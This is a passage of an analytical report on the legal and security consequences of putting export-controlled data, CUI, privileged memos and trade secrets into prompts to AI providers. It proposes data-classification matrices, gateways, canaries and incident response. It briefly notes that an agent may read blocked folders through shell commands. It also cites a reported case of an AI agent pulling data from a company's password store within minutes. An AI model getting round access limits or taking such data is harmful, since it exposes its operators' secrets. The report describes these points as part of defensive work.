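BIS relaxed the proposed rule after companies pointed out that they often decrypt and re-encrypt data on their own servers. It agreed to allow this for shared services such as virus scanning, inside a "security boundary" that must lie within one country. The manufacturer's own gateway can therefore decrypt and re-encrypt the prompt without losing the exclusion, as could a model on the manufacturer's own hardware. A provider that decrypts the prompt in Virginia and passes readable text to a machine in Ireland cannot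 treat its whole network as one boundary.

Customer-managed keys don't solve the problem either. Ryan Heidorn, a compliance expert quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carveout* (2020), said that end-to-end encryption means "you, as an organization, hold the decryption keys". A customer may hold the master key for files an AI provider stores, but the provider still processes readable text when it runs the model.

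Fully homomorphic encryption would meet the condition because the provider never has a key, but it is far too slow. Whether hardware enclaves meet it is less clear. The software inside the enclave decrypts the prompt, but no employee can see it, so a company could argue that no third party has the means of decryption. Neither regulation mentions enclaves, and a careful exporter wouldn't want to be the first to rely on that argument for fighter blade data.

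A request that stays with a US provider in the United States isn't an export, so it doesn't need the exclusion.

### Staff who could read it and staff who do

American AI companies employ many foreign nationals, some of whom may have access to the systems that store prompts. If that access alone counted as a release, almost any prompt containing controlled information would be a deemed export.

In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it doesn't reveal anything. Three commenters asked the agency to add a word such as "actually" to the regulation, but it declined, saying the intent was already clear. The State Department made a statement to the same effect three months later, in the Federal Register (2016).

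This was a change of position for State. According to *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the department had long treated theoretical access by a foreign person as an export. Both statements appear in the explanations that accompany the rules, which carry less weight than the rules themselves. But the regulations' definition of a release supports them.

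It also follows that the model's own processing is not a release, because a release requires a foreign person to learn something and software is not a person.

So the engineer's request caused a release only if a foreign employee of the provider opened the prompt. On a business account that is unlikely, because reviewers normally see only what the safety software flags, but the risk adds up over many prompts. Suppose the software flags one prompt in a thousand, a reviewer opens every flagged prompt, and a third of reviewers are foreign persons. Each prompt would then have a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing a release. A manufacturer that sends 3,000 prompts containing controlled sheets in a year should expect about one release, and has a 63% chance of at least one.

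Those rates are guesses, and the true rate for blade sheets is probably lower, since the software looks for things like hacking and weapons. But an agent that resends the same sheet with every step can reach 3,000 prompts quickly. A personal ChatGPT account is much riskier, because contractors read some ordinary chats that no safety system has flagged.

### The cautious advice

Advice from compliance offices is often stricter than the 2016 statements. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Research Security and Export Control FAQs* states that a researcher who sent controlled documents to the campus print centre, where foreign nationals "might work", would be making a deemed export and committing a violation.

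That overstates the law since 2016, because nobody has released anything until a foreign employee reads the pages. It is better as practical advice, because someone who loads a copier can hardly avoid seeing some of the pages, whereas an AI provider's staff never see most prompts.

Stony Brook University's *Export-Controlled Information* tells researchers not to store, process or share export-controlled information until they know which requirements apply and the safeguards are in place. It doesn't mention AI, but sending this information in a prompt would be processing it. The National Law Review says that government contractors can generally use ChatGPT if their contracts and internal policies allow it, and advises them to check first for export-controlled information and controlled unclassified information (CUI).

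This caution is reasonable even though the law is more lenient. A company that relies on the difference between possible and actual access needs access logs as evidence, and the provider holds the logs for prompts. Some compliance offices may also still be following State's old position.

### Who is responsible for a release

The two regimes differ on who is responsible for a release when an outsider breaks in. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that if a company puts controlled technology in a database and somebody later hacks it, the hacker causes the release, and the "unwitting victim" isn't responsible for the theft. If the October thieves in the Dragos study had taken the blade sheet from a provider, the manufacturer would have a good defense before the Commerce Department.

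The company is still liable if it conspired with the thief, or if it stored the technology with "knowledge" that the thief would break the rules. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this would happen. A company that kept sending sheets through a router after being warned that strangers were reading the traffic would be in a much weaker position.

State's version is less reassuring because its Federal Register notice treats whoever provided the access as an exporter. If a provider gives a foreign engineer access to its logs, the provider would seem to be the exporter, but State could also look at the manufacturer that gave the provider the data. The department says it will assess responsibility by the relative culpability of everyone involved. It also told exporters not to rely on another agency's guidance when interpreting the ITAR, so a company that makes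 fighter blades can't assume that Commerce's hacking example protects it.

Neither agency appears to have published guidance on prompts. Commerce issued AI guidance in May 2025, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes it as covering advanced chips and Americans who knowingly help train models for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The 2016 rules were written with cloud computing in mind and fit prompts fairly well, though cloud storage customers can often keep the only decryption key and AI customers can't. A company that needs certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

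On these facts, the engineer probably hasn't exported the airliner sheet. The company is American, the server is in the United States, and probably no foreign employee opened the prompt. If any of those facts is wrong, the company may need a licence that it doesn't have.

### The same sheet as CUI

If the sheet belongs to a defence contract and qualifies as CUI, the AI provider must meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. Secureframe reasons that a generative AI service processes every prompt, so the Pentagon's clause on cloud services applies.

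If the engineer sends the sheet to an ordinary commercial service that doesn't meet the standard, the company has broken its contract when the request arrives, even if nobody reads the sheet and every employee of the provider is a US citizen. Since the clause also covers services that only transmit the information, a router between the engineer and the provider needs to meet the standard too.

Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't help, because a service that deletes the sheet a second later has still processed it. ZDR could even cause problems, because the clause also requires the provider to preserve evidence after a cyber incident and give government investigators access for forensic analysis, and a provider that keeps little data has less to show them.

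Secureframe benefits when contractors worry about this, but its reading follows the wording closely. A company would struggle to argue that a model replies to a document without processing it.

### Privilege: *United States v. Heppner*

Courts have discussed prompts more in disputes over evidence. Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court, and clients generally lose it if they share those communications with outsiders. Work-product protection, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, is harder to lose. It usually survives unless the party shows the material to its opponent or makes it likely that the opponent will get it.

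In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used Claude to work on his case after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents. He noted that neither he nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

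The judge's first reason was that the privilege covers communications with a lawyer, and Claude isn't one. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that this "alone disposes" of the claim. His second reason was that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. Paul Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* explains that Heppner had given information from his lawyers to a public tool, whose privacy policy told users that the company collected their inputs and the replies. The policy also allowed the company to train on this data and disclose it to government authorities. Rakoff refused work-product protection because Heppner had not prepared the documents at his lawyers' direction.

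A Lawfare article criticises the ruling for treating the privacy policy as decisive. Law firms routinely store privileged files with cloud companies without losing the privilege, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance takes a similar approach.

The criticism is persuasive about confidentiality, but it doesn't affect the first reason. A client who asks a chatbot for legal advice isn't talking to a lawyer, whatever the contract says. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* makes this point against reading *Heppner* as a warning only about consumer accounts. The judge quoted with approval the view that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional, and a business account doesn't provide one.

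The contract should matter more when the privileged document already exists. If the turbine manufacturer's lawyer writes a privileged memo on whether the company broke export law, and a manager pastes it into an AI tool for a summary, the dispute would be over whether the manager gave up the privilege. Under *Heppner*'s reasoning, using a consumer account with terms like those in that case might be enough to lose it, and prosecutors could then read the memo. The law firm O'Melveny thinks business versions, which promise to keep prompts confidential and not train on them, could at least arguably support a reasonable expectation of privacy.

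*Heppner* leaves several questions open and doesn't bind other courts. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that the court didn't consider whether opting out of training would have helped the defendant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, including questions about tools that aren't public and clients who use AI because their lawyer told them to.

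### Rulings the other way

A week before the *Heppner* opinion, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result on work product. The plaintiff in *Warner v. Gilbarco* was representing herself and had used AI tools to prepare her case, and the defendants wanted the records. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that Judge Anthony Patti refused to order them handed over, writing that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He reasoned that work-product protection would disappear from almost every modern drafting environment if uploading something to an AI platform waived it.

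The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Judge Patti didn't decide anything about attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out. *Warner* also involved a litigant who had no lawyer to direct her work. Work-product protection survives most disclosures to anyone but the opponent, so a court could consider AI companies third parties and still rule as Judge Patti did.

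In June the Texas Business Court took the same side in *Tate Group v. Legacy*. The judge privately reviewed a company's withheld ChatGPT conversations and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily gives up work-product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he agreed with two federal courts and expressly disagreed with a third.

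According to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026), the judge still ordered the executive who wrote the prompts to identify every document produced in the case that he had put into ChatGPT. Some were subject to a protective order, which limits what a party may do with its opponent's documents, and the judge left open whether the executive had broken it. If a lawsuit required a rival to give its blade drawings to the turbine manufacturer, an engineer there who pasted them into a chatbot could face the same question.

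Litigants have started trying to settle this question in advance. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (D. Colo. 2026), the defendant asked the court to add AI terms to the parties' protective order, and the judge had to consider how far such an order should restrict AI use. Companies that exchange sensitive documents in lawsuits would do well to agree on AI terms before anyone uploads those documents to a model.

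Zero data retention (ZDR) would not have helped Heppner much, because the FBI found the documents in his home, not at Anthropic. It could strengthen an argument that a business user expected confidentiality, but none of these rulings depended on it.

### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

Trade-secret law is the most favorable of the four to AI use. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The casting temperatures easily meet the value condition, so disputes about prompts would mostly concern the secrecy measures.

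The owner of a trade secret can share it with people who have a duty to protect it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to someone with no such duty loses the property right in it. A business contract that binds the AI provider to confidentiality therefore protects a secret in much the same way as an agreement with a supplier. Vinti and Choy's view that enterprise tools are generally safe for trade secrets follows from this.

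The measures don't have to be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses gave outside machine shops drawings of its parts under confidentiality agreements and let them keep copies. The trial judge thought this too careless to deserve protection. The appeal court disagreed and sent the case back, because stricter security costs money and slows production, and a jury should weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. The turbine manufacturer could make the same argument for using a good model under a good contract.

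Companies do lose trade secret cases when they ignore easy precautions. In *Smash Franchise Partners v. Kanda Holdings*, a 2020 Delaware case, a franchisor had discussed its business on Zoom calls that used the same meeting code every time, with no password and no screening of who joined. The court found that it had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. An employer that knows its staff paste process sheets into personal AI accounts and does nothing would look similarly careless.

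If the engineer slips only once, a court would probably still find the manufacturer's measures reasonable, provided the manufacturer forbids personal accounts, supplies a business one and acts when it discovers a breach. The information might also remain a trade secret, since a chat in a provider's logs isn't generally known in the industry. Consumer terms that allow training and human review make this harder to argue, because the provider may owe the manufacturer no duty of confidence.

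The duty also has to bind everyone who handles the prompt. A contract with a router doesn't bind a seller on an online marketplace who reads prompts from a Mac in France. Before November 2026 a company might have said it had no reason to expect a seller to read its prompts, but Dragos's results will make it harder to argue that sending a secret through a chain of unknown resellers is reasonable.

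If a thief takes the sheet from the provider, the owner can still ask a court to order the thief, and anyone who knowingly received the sheet, to stop using it and pay damages. This works only while few people have the information and the owner can find them. A court can't make the temperatures secret again once somebody publishes them.

### The four tests side by side

| Test | What triggers it | Does ZDR change the result? | Can the harm be undone? |
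|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | The sheet goes to a foreign company or a server abroad, or a foreign person actually reads it | Not if the sheet goes abroad; otherwise it makes a reading much less likely | No. Nobody can unlearn the process, though reporting the mistake usually lowers the penalty |
| CUI cloud rule | A cloud service that falls short of the standard stores, processes or transmits the sheet | No | Partly. The company can secure or delete the copies, but it has still broken the contract |
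| Privilege | The user consults an AI instead of a lawyer, or shares a privileged document without a reasonable expectation of confidentiality | It may support a claim of confidentiality; courts haven't decided | Rarely, once the other side has read the document |
| Trade secrets | The owner fails to take reasonable measures, or the secret becomes generally known | It helps to show reasonable measures, but a confidentiality duty matters more | Sometimes, by court order, while few people know the secret |

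The strong claim, that sending a prompt is legally the same as giving a document to a third party, holds for CUI, where the provider's system must meet the standard regardless of who reads the sheet. It also works well for trade secrets, since an AI company under a duty of confidence is in much the same position as Rockwell's machine shops. In privilege cases, courts don't yet agree whether an AI tool is a third party or more like a word processor.

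Export law supports treating prompts as disclosures more than critics might expect, but the resulting conclusion is milder than supporters want. Giving the blade sheet to an AI provider in the United States isn't an export, and neither is giving it to an American consulting firm. In both cases, the company would have a problem if a foreign employee of the recipient read the sheet. But a consultant has to read it to do the work, while a model can do the work without any person seeing it. A prompt to a US provider in the United States is therefore usually less of a disclosure than the same sheet sent to a consultant.

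The strong claim also says that a company should keep the same records for a prompt as for a consultant, and export law fully supports this. A company can ask a consulting firm who worked on the project. If an investigator asks the turbine manufacturer which of the provider's employees opened the sheet, the manufacturer will need an answer from the provider, so its contract should give it the right to get one.

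## Deciding which information may go to which model

The turbine manufacturer can't ask its lawyers to work through four legal tests every time an engineer wants a document tidied. It has to classify its information, list the AI services staff may use, and decide in advance which classes of information may go to each service, much as a technology control plan specifies who may read a drawing. The company also needs logs and a plan for when someone sends information to the wrong service.

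Several American universities publish tables showing which AI tools may handle which types of data. The University of Alaska's *AI Tool Guidance* (2025) rates each tool against each type of data, with separate columns for export-controlled information and CUI. It rates the free version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as low risk for public data and high risk for nearly everything else. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* allows Microsoft 365 Copilot for restricted data, but not for CUI or export-controlled data. The University of Central Florida allows Copilot to handle CUI and export-controlled data only inside a protected system called Knight Shield, and warns that approval for one regulated type of data doesn't carry over to another.

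The universities mostly agree that free accounts are for public information and that ordinary internal work is allowed under a contract. They also agree that a contract isn't enough for CUI or export-controlled data.

### Classifying the information

Five classes cover most of what the manufacturer holds:

- *Public*: brochures, published patents, job adverts.
- *Internal*: rotas, meeting notes, most email.
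- *Trade secret*: supplier prices, or a polishing method that export law doesn't control.
- *CUI*: anything the government protects under a defence contract.
- *Export-controlled*: the blade process sheets.

A document that belongs to several classes is subject to the rules for all of them. A fighter blade sheet made under a defence contract is usually a trade secret, CUI and export-controlled at once.

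Classifying folders is better than classifying prompts. An engineer about to press Enter is badly placed to make a legal judgement, and an engineer using an agent doesn't know what the prompt will contain. The company should therefore give an agent's prompts the strictest classification of anything the agent can open.

Unlabelled files need a default classification. On the engineering drive, it makes sense to treat them as export-controlled until a qualified person has reviewed them, because wrongly withholding a document delays it by a day, while a wrongful disclosure can't be reversed. Applying that default to the whole company would bring back the over-marking problem, and staff would learn to ignore the labels.

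### Listing the routes

A route is a particular account, model and set of features. Naming the provider isn't enough to identify a route, because in June 2026 the same Anthropic contract could give zero retention for one Claude model and 30 days for another. Saying that the organization has zero data retention (ZDR) isn't enough either if staff can upload files that stay until somebody deletes them.

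For each route, the company should write down what the provider stores, who can read it, where the model runs and when somebody last checked. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests asking separately about logs, metadata and safety signals, because a provider can delete prompts but keep all three. New models should not be on the approved list by default, even if they come from a provider the company already uses.

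Paperwork alone isn't enough. Coalfire Federal, which assesses defence contractors, warns in *AI and CUI* (2026) that assessors look for controls that are "configured and operating rather than only licensed."

### The matrix

In the table, "government cloud" means an AI service that meets the FedRAMP Moderate standard or higher. "Customer-held storage" means schemes like Anthropic's EFS and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

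| | Consumer account | Business account | ZDR | Customer-held storage | Government cloud | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade secret | No | Less valuable secrets only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CUI | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, on a compliant system |
| Export-controlled | No | No | EAR only, case by case | EAR only, case by case | Yes, if only US persons have access | Yes, under a control plan |

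**Public information** can go to any model, because anyone could already find it. The question sent with it may still reveal something. For example, an engineer who asks a consumer chatbot to compare a rival's published patents gives a hint of what their own company is working on.

**Internal information** shouldn't go to consumer accounts, where contractors may read chats and the provider may use them to improve its models. The University of Montana's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Data Protection* gives staff a good rule of thumb, which is to put nothing into a public tool that they wouldn't post publicly. Any business contract with a confidentiality clause is good enough for rotas and meeting notes. The stricter routes also work, but the company would be paying for protection it doesn't need.

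**Trade secrets** may go only to a recipient with a duty of confidence, which rules out consumer accounts. An ordinary business account meets the legal test, so whether to use one is a commercial judgement. If one leak would end the company's lead, thirty days of prompts is a lot to leave in the provider's logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces how much the provider stores. Customer-held storage moves the prompts to the company's own account, where a rival's lawyers could demand them in a lawsuit. Government cloud works if the contract includes the confidentiality clause, and a self-hosted model works if the company limits who can read its logs.

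**CUI** has the simplest row, because the test is the provider's security standard. Consumer and ordinary business accounts fail it. ZDR fails too, because deleting the prompt afterwards doesn't change that standard. Customer-held storage also fails, even though the customer has the keys. The Department of War has confirmed that encrypted CUI is still CUI, and that a cloud service below FedRAMP Moderate can't store it even in encrypted form. The model would also still be processing readable text on a service that doesn't qualify.

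Vendors disagree about which FedRAMP level is required. Daymark's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in GCC High* treats commercial AI services without FedRAMP High as a compliance problem, whereas Coalfire puts the requirement at Moderate. The department's own answers support Coalfire. A provider without FedRAMP authorisation can qualify as equivalent only if it meets all the Moderate controls and a recognised assessor checks them. SOC 2, the usual commercial security audit, isn't enough.

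Security requirements for defence contractors may become stricter. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* explains that the 2026 defence policy law directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and add it to the contractor rules.

Reasonable companies will differ on the **export-controlled information** row. Sending an airliner blade sheet to an American provider that runs its model in the United States usually isn't an export, so a "no" for business accounts is stricter than the law. The reason for the "no" is that the manufacturer needs to be able to tell an investigator where the model ran and who opened the logs, and default terms may not provide that information.

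Zero data retention (ZDR) removes most of the text a foreign reviewer could open, so an export officer could approve it for an EAR-controlled sheet if the provider also promises in writing to run the model in the United States. The officer could approve customer-held storage on the same condition, but the company's own administrators can then open the records and must be allowed to see them. ITAR data should stay off both because the State Department's rules are stricter and its penalties are larger.

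ITAR data usually goes in a government cloud, but FedRAMP doesn't require the cloud's staff to be American. Coalfire notes that contractors often meet ITAR requirements with GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for defence work, and that many prime contractors require it. Self-hosting a model also works if the server is in the United States and its administrators are on the control plan's list.

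The engineer with the airliner sheet therefore needs the export officer's approval or a stricter service. The engineer with the fighter sheet usually has to meet the requirements in three rows (trade secret, CUI and export-controlled), and only a government cloud limited to US persons or a compliant in-house model meets all three.

### Gateways, filters and redaction

The company's gateway can enforce the matrix by checking which project a request belongs to and forwarding it only to a route approved for that project.

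A gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it, which excludes prompts sent from a personal phone or by a software supplier that calls an AI model from its own servers. It is also an attractive target for attackers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes routers as a security boundary for coding agents, and a gateway is one too, since anyone who took it over could read the prompts and alter an agent's commands.

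Data-loss filters inspect text before it is sent. Some look for fixed formats such as card numbers, some compare the text with fingerprints of known documents, and some use a classifier to guess whether it is sensitive. They are good at catching passwords and access keys, which often have a recognisable shape, and McDaniel argues for blocking those on the laptop, before they reach any router. A casting temperature is hard to catch because it looks like any other number. Retyping a paragraph or photographing a page can also defeat a fingerprint.

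Suppose 260 of the manufacturer's 10,000 daily prompts contain something sensitive, as Harmonic's average would imply. A filter that catches 90% of them misses 26 a day. If it also wrongly stops 2% of the harmless prompts, that adds about 195 false alerts a day, nearly half of all alerts. The 90% and 2% are guesses. A buyer can't work out how many sensitive prompts a filter misses from the vendors' published counts, which cover only what their filters found.

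Redaction works when the model doesn't need the hidden information. Software can replace each temperature with a label such as T1, ask the model to fix the layout, and put the numbers back in the reply. This is better than deleting the numbers, but the text still contains the order of the steps and the pattern of cooling holes. Using labels also fails if the engineer asks why blades are cracking, because the model would need the temperatures to answer.

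### Sealed hardware and attestation

A customer who relies on a hardware enclave has to know that the machine at the other end really is one and is running the right software. Attestation establishes this in four steps:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software loaded into the enclave.
2. The processor signs that measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The signed statement also covers the enclave's encryption key and a random number from the customer, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
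3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
4. Only if both are right does it encrypt the prompt to that enclave and send it.

Speed used to be a fair reason to refuse confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same eight-chip machine with protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed. SGLang, a program for serving models, lost 35–39% on a single chip with its default settings, because the protection made it wait for each new token to come back from the chip before planning the next step. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, though the paired design is sound. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

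Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is safe, as Xie and colleagues point out. The NEAR AI break-in happened through a flaw in software of this kind. The operator of their sealed router can also see the length and timing of each message.

Physical access is a bigger problem. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech had built TEE.fail, an attack that places a device, made from parts costing under $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, so a machine could pass the customer's check while running the AI workload with no protection.

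Doing this requires physical access to the server, which rules out most thieves, but the customer still has to trust whoever guards the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about cloud operators. For the matrix, an attested enclave is a good reason to prefer one provider over another within a permitted cell. It isn't yet a reason to change a "no" to a "yes", since neither export agency has said how it would treat attested enclaves.

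### Limiting what an agent can read

Agents usually run with their user's permissions, and engineers often have access to far more than one task needs. The best fix is to give the agent its own account that can open only one project folder. For CUI, the agent's access also determines how much the company has to secure. Under Coalfire's rule, Copilot is within the scope of the assessment if it can reach a document library containing CUI, even if no one has asked it about those documents.

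The limit on which files an agent can read has to be set in the operating system or the file server. If a company blocks a folder only in the agent's file-reading tool, the agent may still read the folder's files with a shell command. Connectors, which link an assistant to email or shared drives, need their own review because SMU warns that their security can differ from the main tool's.

Some agents carry notes from one session to the next, which is easy to overlook. An agent that worked on the fighter sheet on Monday could send part of it with a request about the canteen menu on Tuesday, possibly to a different provider. Each class of work therefore needs its own agent memory as well as its own folder.

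### Logs and planted secrets

The gateway should record who sent each request, which route it took, and which files the agent opened. It should normally store file names and fingerprints instead of the full text, so that the log doesn't become another copy of the company's sensitive information.

Logs can't show what happens after a prompt leaves. For that the manufacturer can run a small version of the Dragos experiment, with canaries in fake prompts. If somebody steals and uses a share *p* of the prompts at random, the chance that *n* canaries reveal it is

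1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 0.1%, 1,000 canaries have a 63% chance of revealing the theft, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance. The number needed for 95% is roughly three divided by the share the company wants to detect, so detecting a 1% theft takes about 300.

A company that adds 100 canaries a day to its 10,000 daily prompts will have sent 3,000 canaries after a month. If none has fired, the company can be fairly confident that less than 0.1% of its prompts are being stolen. That still allows for almost ten stolen prompts a day, or almost 300 over the month.

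The formula also assumes that the thief uses what they steal. If they try only one stolen secret in ten, the company needs about 30,000 canaries, and if they want blade designs and ignore passwords, no number of canaries is enough. Real thefts can also happen in bursts, as the largest one in the Dragos study did. Spacing 100 canaries evenly puts one roughly every 14 minutes, so a thief who copied everything for half an hour would get at least two.

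The company has to send canaries over the same routes as its real work, because it can't infer anything about one provider from a result for another. If Dragos's two million prompts were spread evenly over about 2,000 routes, each route received roughly 1,000. That is enough to reliably detect a theft rate of 0.3% on each route, but not 0.1%.

### When something goes to the wrong place

Sooner or later an engineer will paste a controlled sheet into a personal account. The company should immediately replace any passwords in the prompt, without waiting to learn whether anyone took them. McDaniel cites a case Microsoft observed in which an AI agent went from scanning public code to removing data from a company's password store in about five minutes.

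Before anyone deletes the chat, the company needs a copy of what the engineer sent and, if the provider will supply it, a record of who opened the sheet. That record may be the only proof that no foreign person read it. The company can then ask for deletion.

The company then faces legal deadlines. Coalfire classes CUI in a personal AI account as a "spillage event," regardless of who owns the device. Under the Pentagon's contract clause, unintentional disclosure is a compromise, so the 72-hour reporting rule may well apply. If ITAR data has reached China, the company must tell the State Department immediately. For other export mistakes, it has to decide whether to disclose them voluntarily.

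Companies also have to look for mistakes nobody reports. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside cybersecurity assessors had been finding export violations that contractors didn't know about. That check has mostly gone because those assessments are suspended. The False Claims Act covers "reckless disregard" as well as lying, so an executive who knows that staff paste CUI into chatbots and signs the yearly affirmation anyway is taking a personal risk.

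### What large companies did in 2026

In June, within two days of Claude Fable 5's launch, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company objected to the 30-day retention rule. According to *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026), the block covered employees' use of the model through GitHub Copilot, and they could still use other Claude models under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft was selling Claude Fable 5 to its own customers at the same time.

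In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work, including the three in its title, were demanding new guarantees, cutting back their use of the models, or ending it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* added that some companies now limit which models staff may use for each task, and that some big users consider air-gapped servers (machines with no outside network connection) vital.

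Many of these companies fear that the AI laboratories will learn from their customers' work and then compete with them. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir both warned about this in July. Nadella complained that customers pay for AI twice, in money and then in the know-how they reveal. Both men's companies sell other ways to use AI. None of these reports documents a laboratory training on a business customer's prompts without permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic deny doing so.

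The restrictions make sense even without that fear. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mostly for the US government, has to know who holds its clients' data, whatever the laboratory does with it. Anthropic also relaxed its rule within three months because of pressure from customers.

### Moving to self-hosted models

Some companies went further and started running open models, which anyone can download, on equipment they control. Forlini reports that executives now call this "sovereign AI," a term that used to refer to governments. Companies that do this don't have to rely on anyone else's promises about data retention.

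Running an open model on one's own hardware gives up some capability and requires people who can operate the system. The best open models trail the best closed ones, particularly on the coding and financial analysis Forlini mentions, and a cheap office machine can run only small ones. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility." The weaker model is good enough for tidying a process sheet, but an engineer trying to find out why a batch of blades keeps failing would notice the difference.

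A defence contractor's in-house server that handles CUI has to meet the same 110 requirements as the rest of its network, and the Department of War's guidance suggests that adding a system nobody has assessed can mean a new assessment. Coalfire notes that the 2026 defence law also bars contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on the department's contracts. The ban appears to cover even a self-hosted copy, which would send nothing to China, because it concerns who developed the model.

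A halfway option is to rent computers in a government cloud and install an open model on them. Precision Federal, a small vendor, recommends this for teams that want to train a model further on controlled unclassified information (CUI). The cloud company's authorisation covers the machines, but the customer remains responsible for everything about the model, including controlling who can read its logs.

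### Whether strict rules push staff to personal accounts

One objection is that engineers with deadlines will ignore these rules. If the approved tool is slow and a better one is forbidden, they will use the better one at home, where the company has no contract with the provider and no log of the prompts.

There is some evidence that people keep using personal AI tools at work even when their employer tries to control it. Software AG, a German software company, surveyed 6,000 office workers in 2024, and nearly half said they would keep using their personal AI tools even if their employer banned them. Survey answers don't always match behaviour, but Harmonic found that about 17% of sensitive exposures went through personal or free accounts, at companies that had bought software to monitor for such exposures. Daymark, which installs Copilot for defence contractors, says unapproved AI use is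 the most common compliance finding related to Copilot, and warns that installing the approved tool without addressing the habit only moves the problem.

None of this shows that strict rules cause the leaks. Information also leaks under lax rules, through tools that staff are allowed to use. Samsung's three leaks happened in the weeks after it let staff use ChatGPT, before any ban. The head of CISA also had permission when he uploaded his documents, under an exception to a strict rule.

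The evidence does support the view that a ban with no alternative is a bad rule. In the matrix, every class of information has at least one route marked "yes", and the manufacturer has to make that route usable. If a government cloud account takes six weeks to arrive, the engineer with the fighter sheet in effect has no approved route. The manufacturer could track how long staff wait for an approved account and how often the gateway blocks a request that an export officer later allows. If either number is high, it should expect engineers to be photographing process sheets with their phones to get around the rule.

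## Prompts that contain dangerous technical knowledge

Suppose the turbine manufacturer's security team finds a flaw in the software that runs its grinding machines. Thousands of other factories use the same software, and its maker doesn't know about the flaw yet. The team asks a model to help write a report to the maker. The prompt contains none of the manufacturer's trade secrets and probably nothing that export law controls, so the company's own rules would class it as internal and allow it on any business account. But if the prompt leaked, an attacker could use it to break into any of those factories.

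A leak of the process sheet would mainly hurt the manufacturer, which can weigh that loss against the benefit of a better model, negotiate terms and sue if the provider breaks them. But the manufacturer can't accept the risk of leaking the software flaw on behalf of other factories, and a provider's promise to compensate its customer wouldn't cover them. Suppose a leak of the flaw would cost the manufacturer $1 million and everyone else $500 million, and the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of sending the prompt is then $100 for the manufacturer but about $50,000 in total. Saving an engineer an afternoon's work is easily worth $100, but not $50,000.

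Export control already protects the public as well as the owner, but an owner can still usually publish its own dual-use technology. The sender's consent matters much less when the information could help someone cause mass harm, as with unpublished work on a dangerous pathogen, an unpatched flaw in widely used software, or the design of a nuclear weapon. The danger from a software flaw mostly ends once users install the fix, while a weapon design can stay dangerous for decades.

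### Information that is secret from the start

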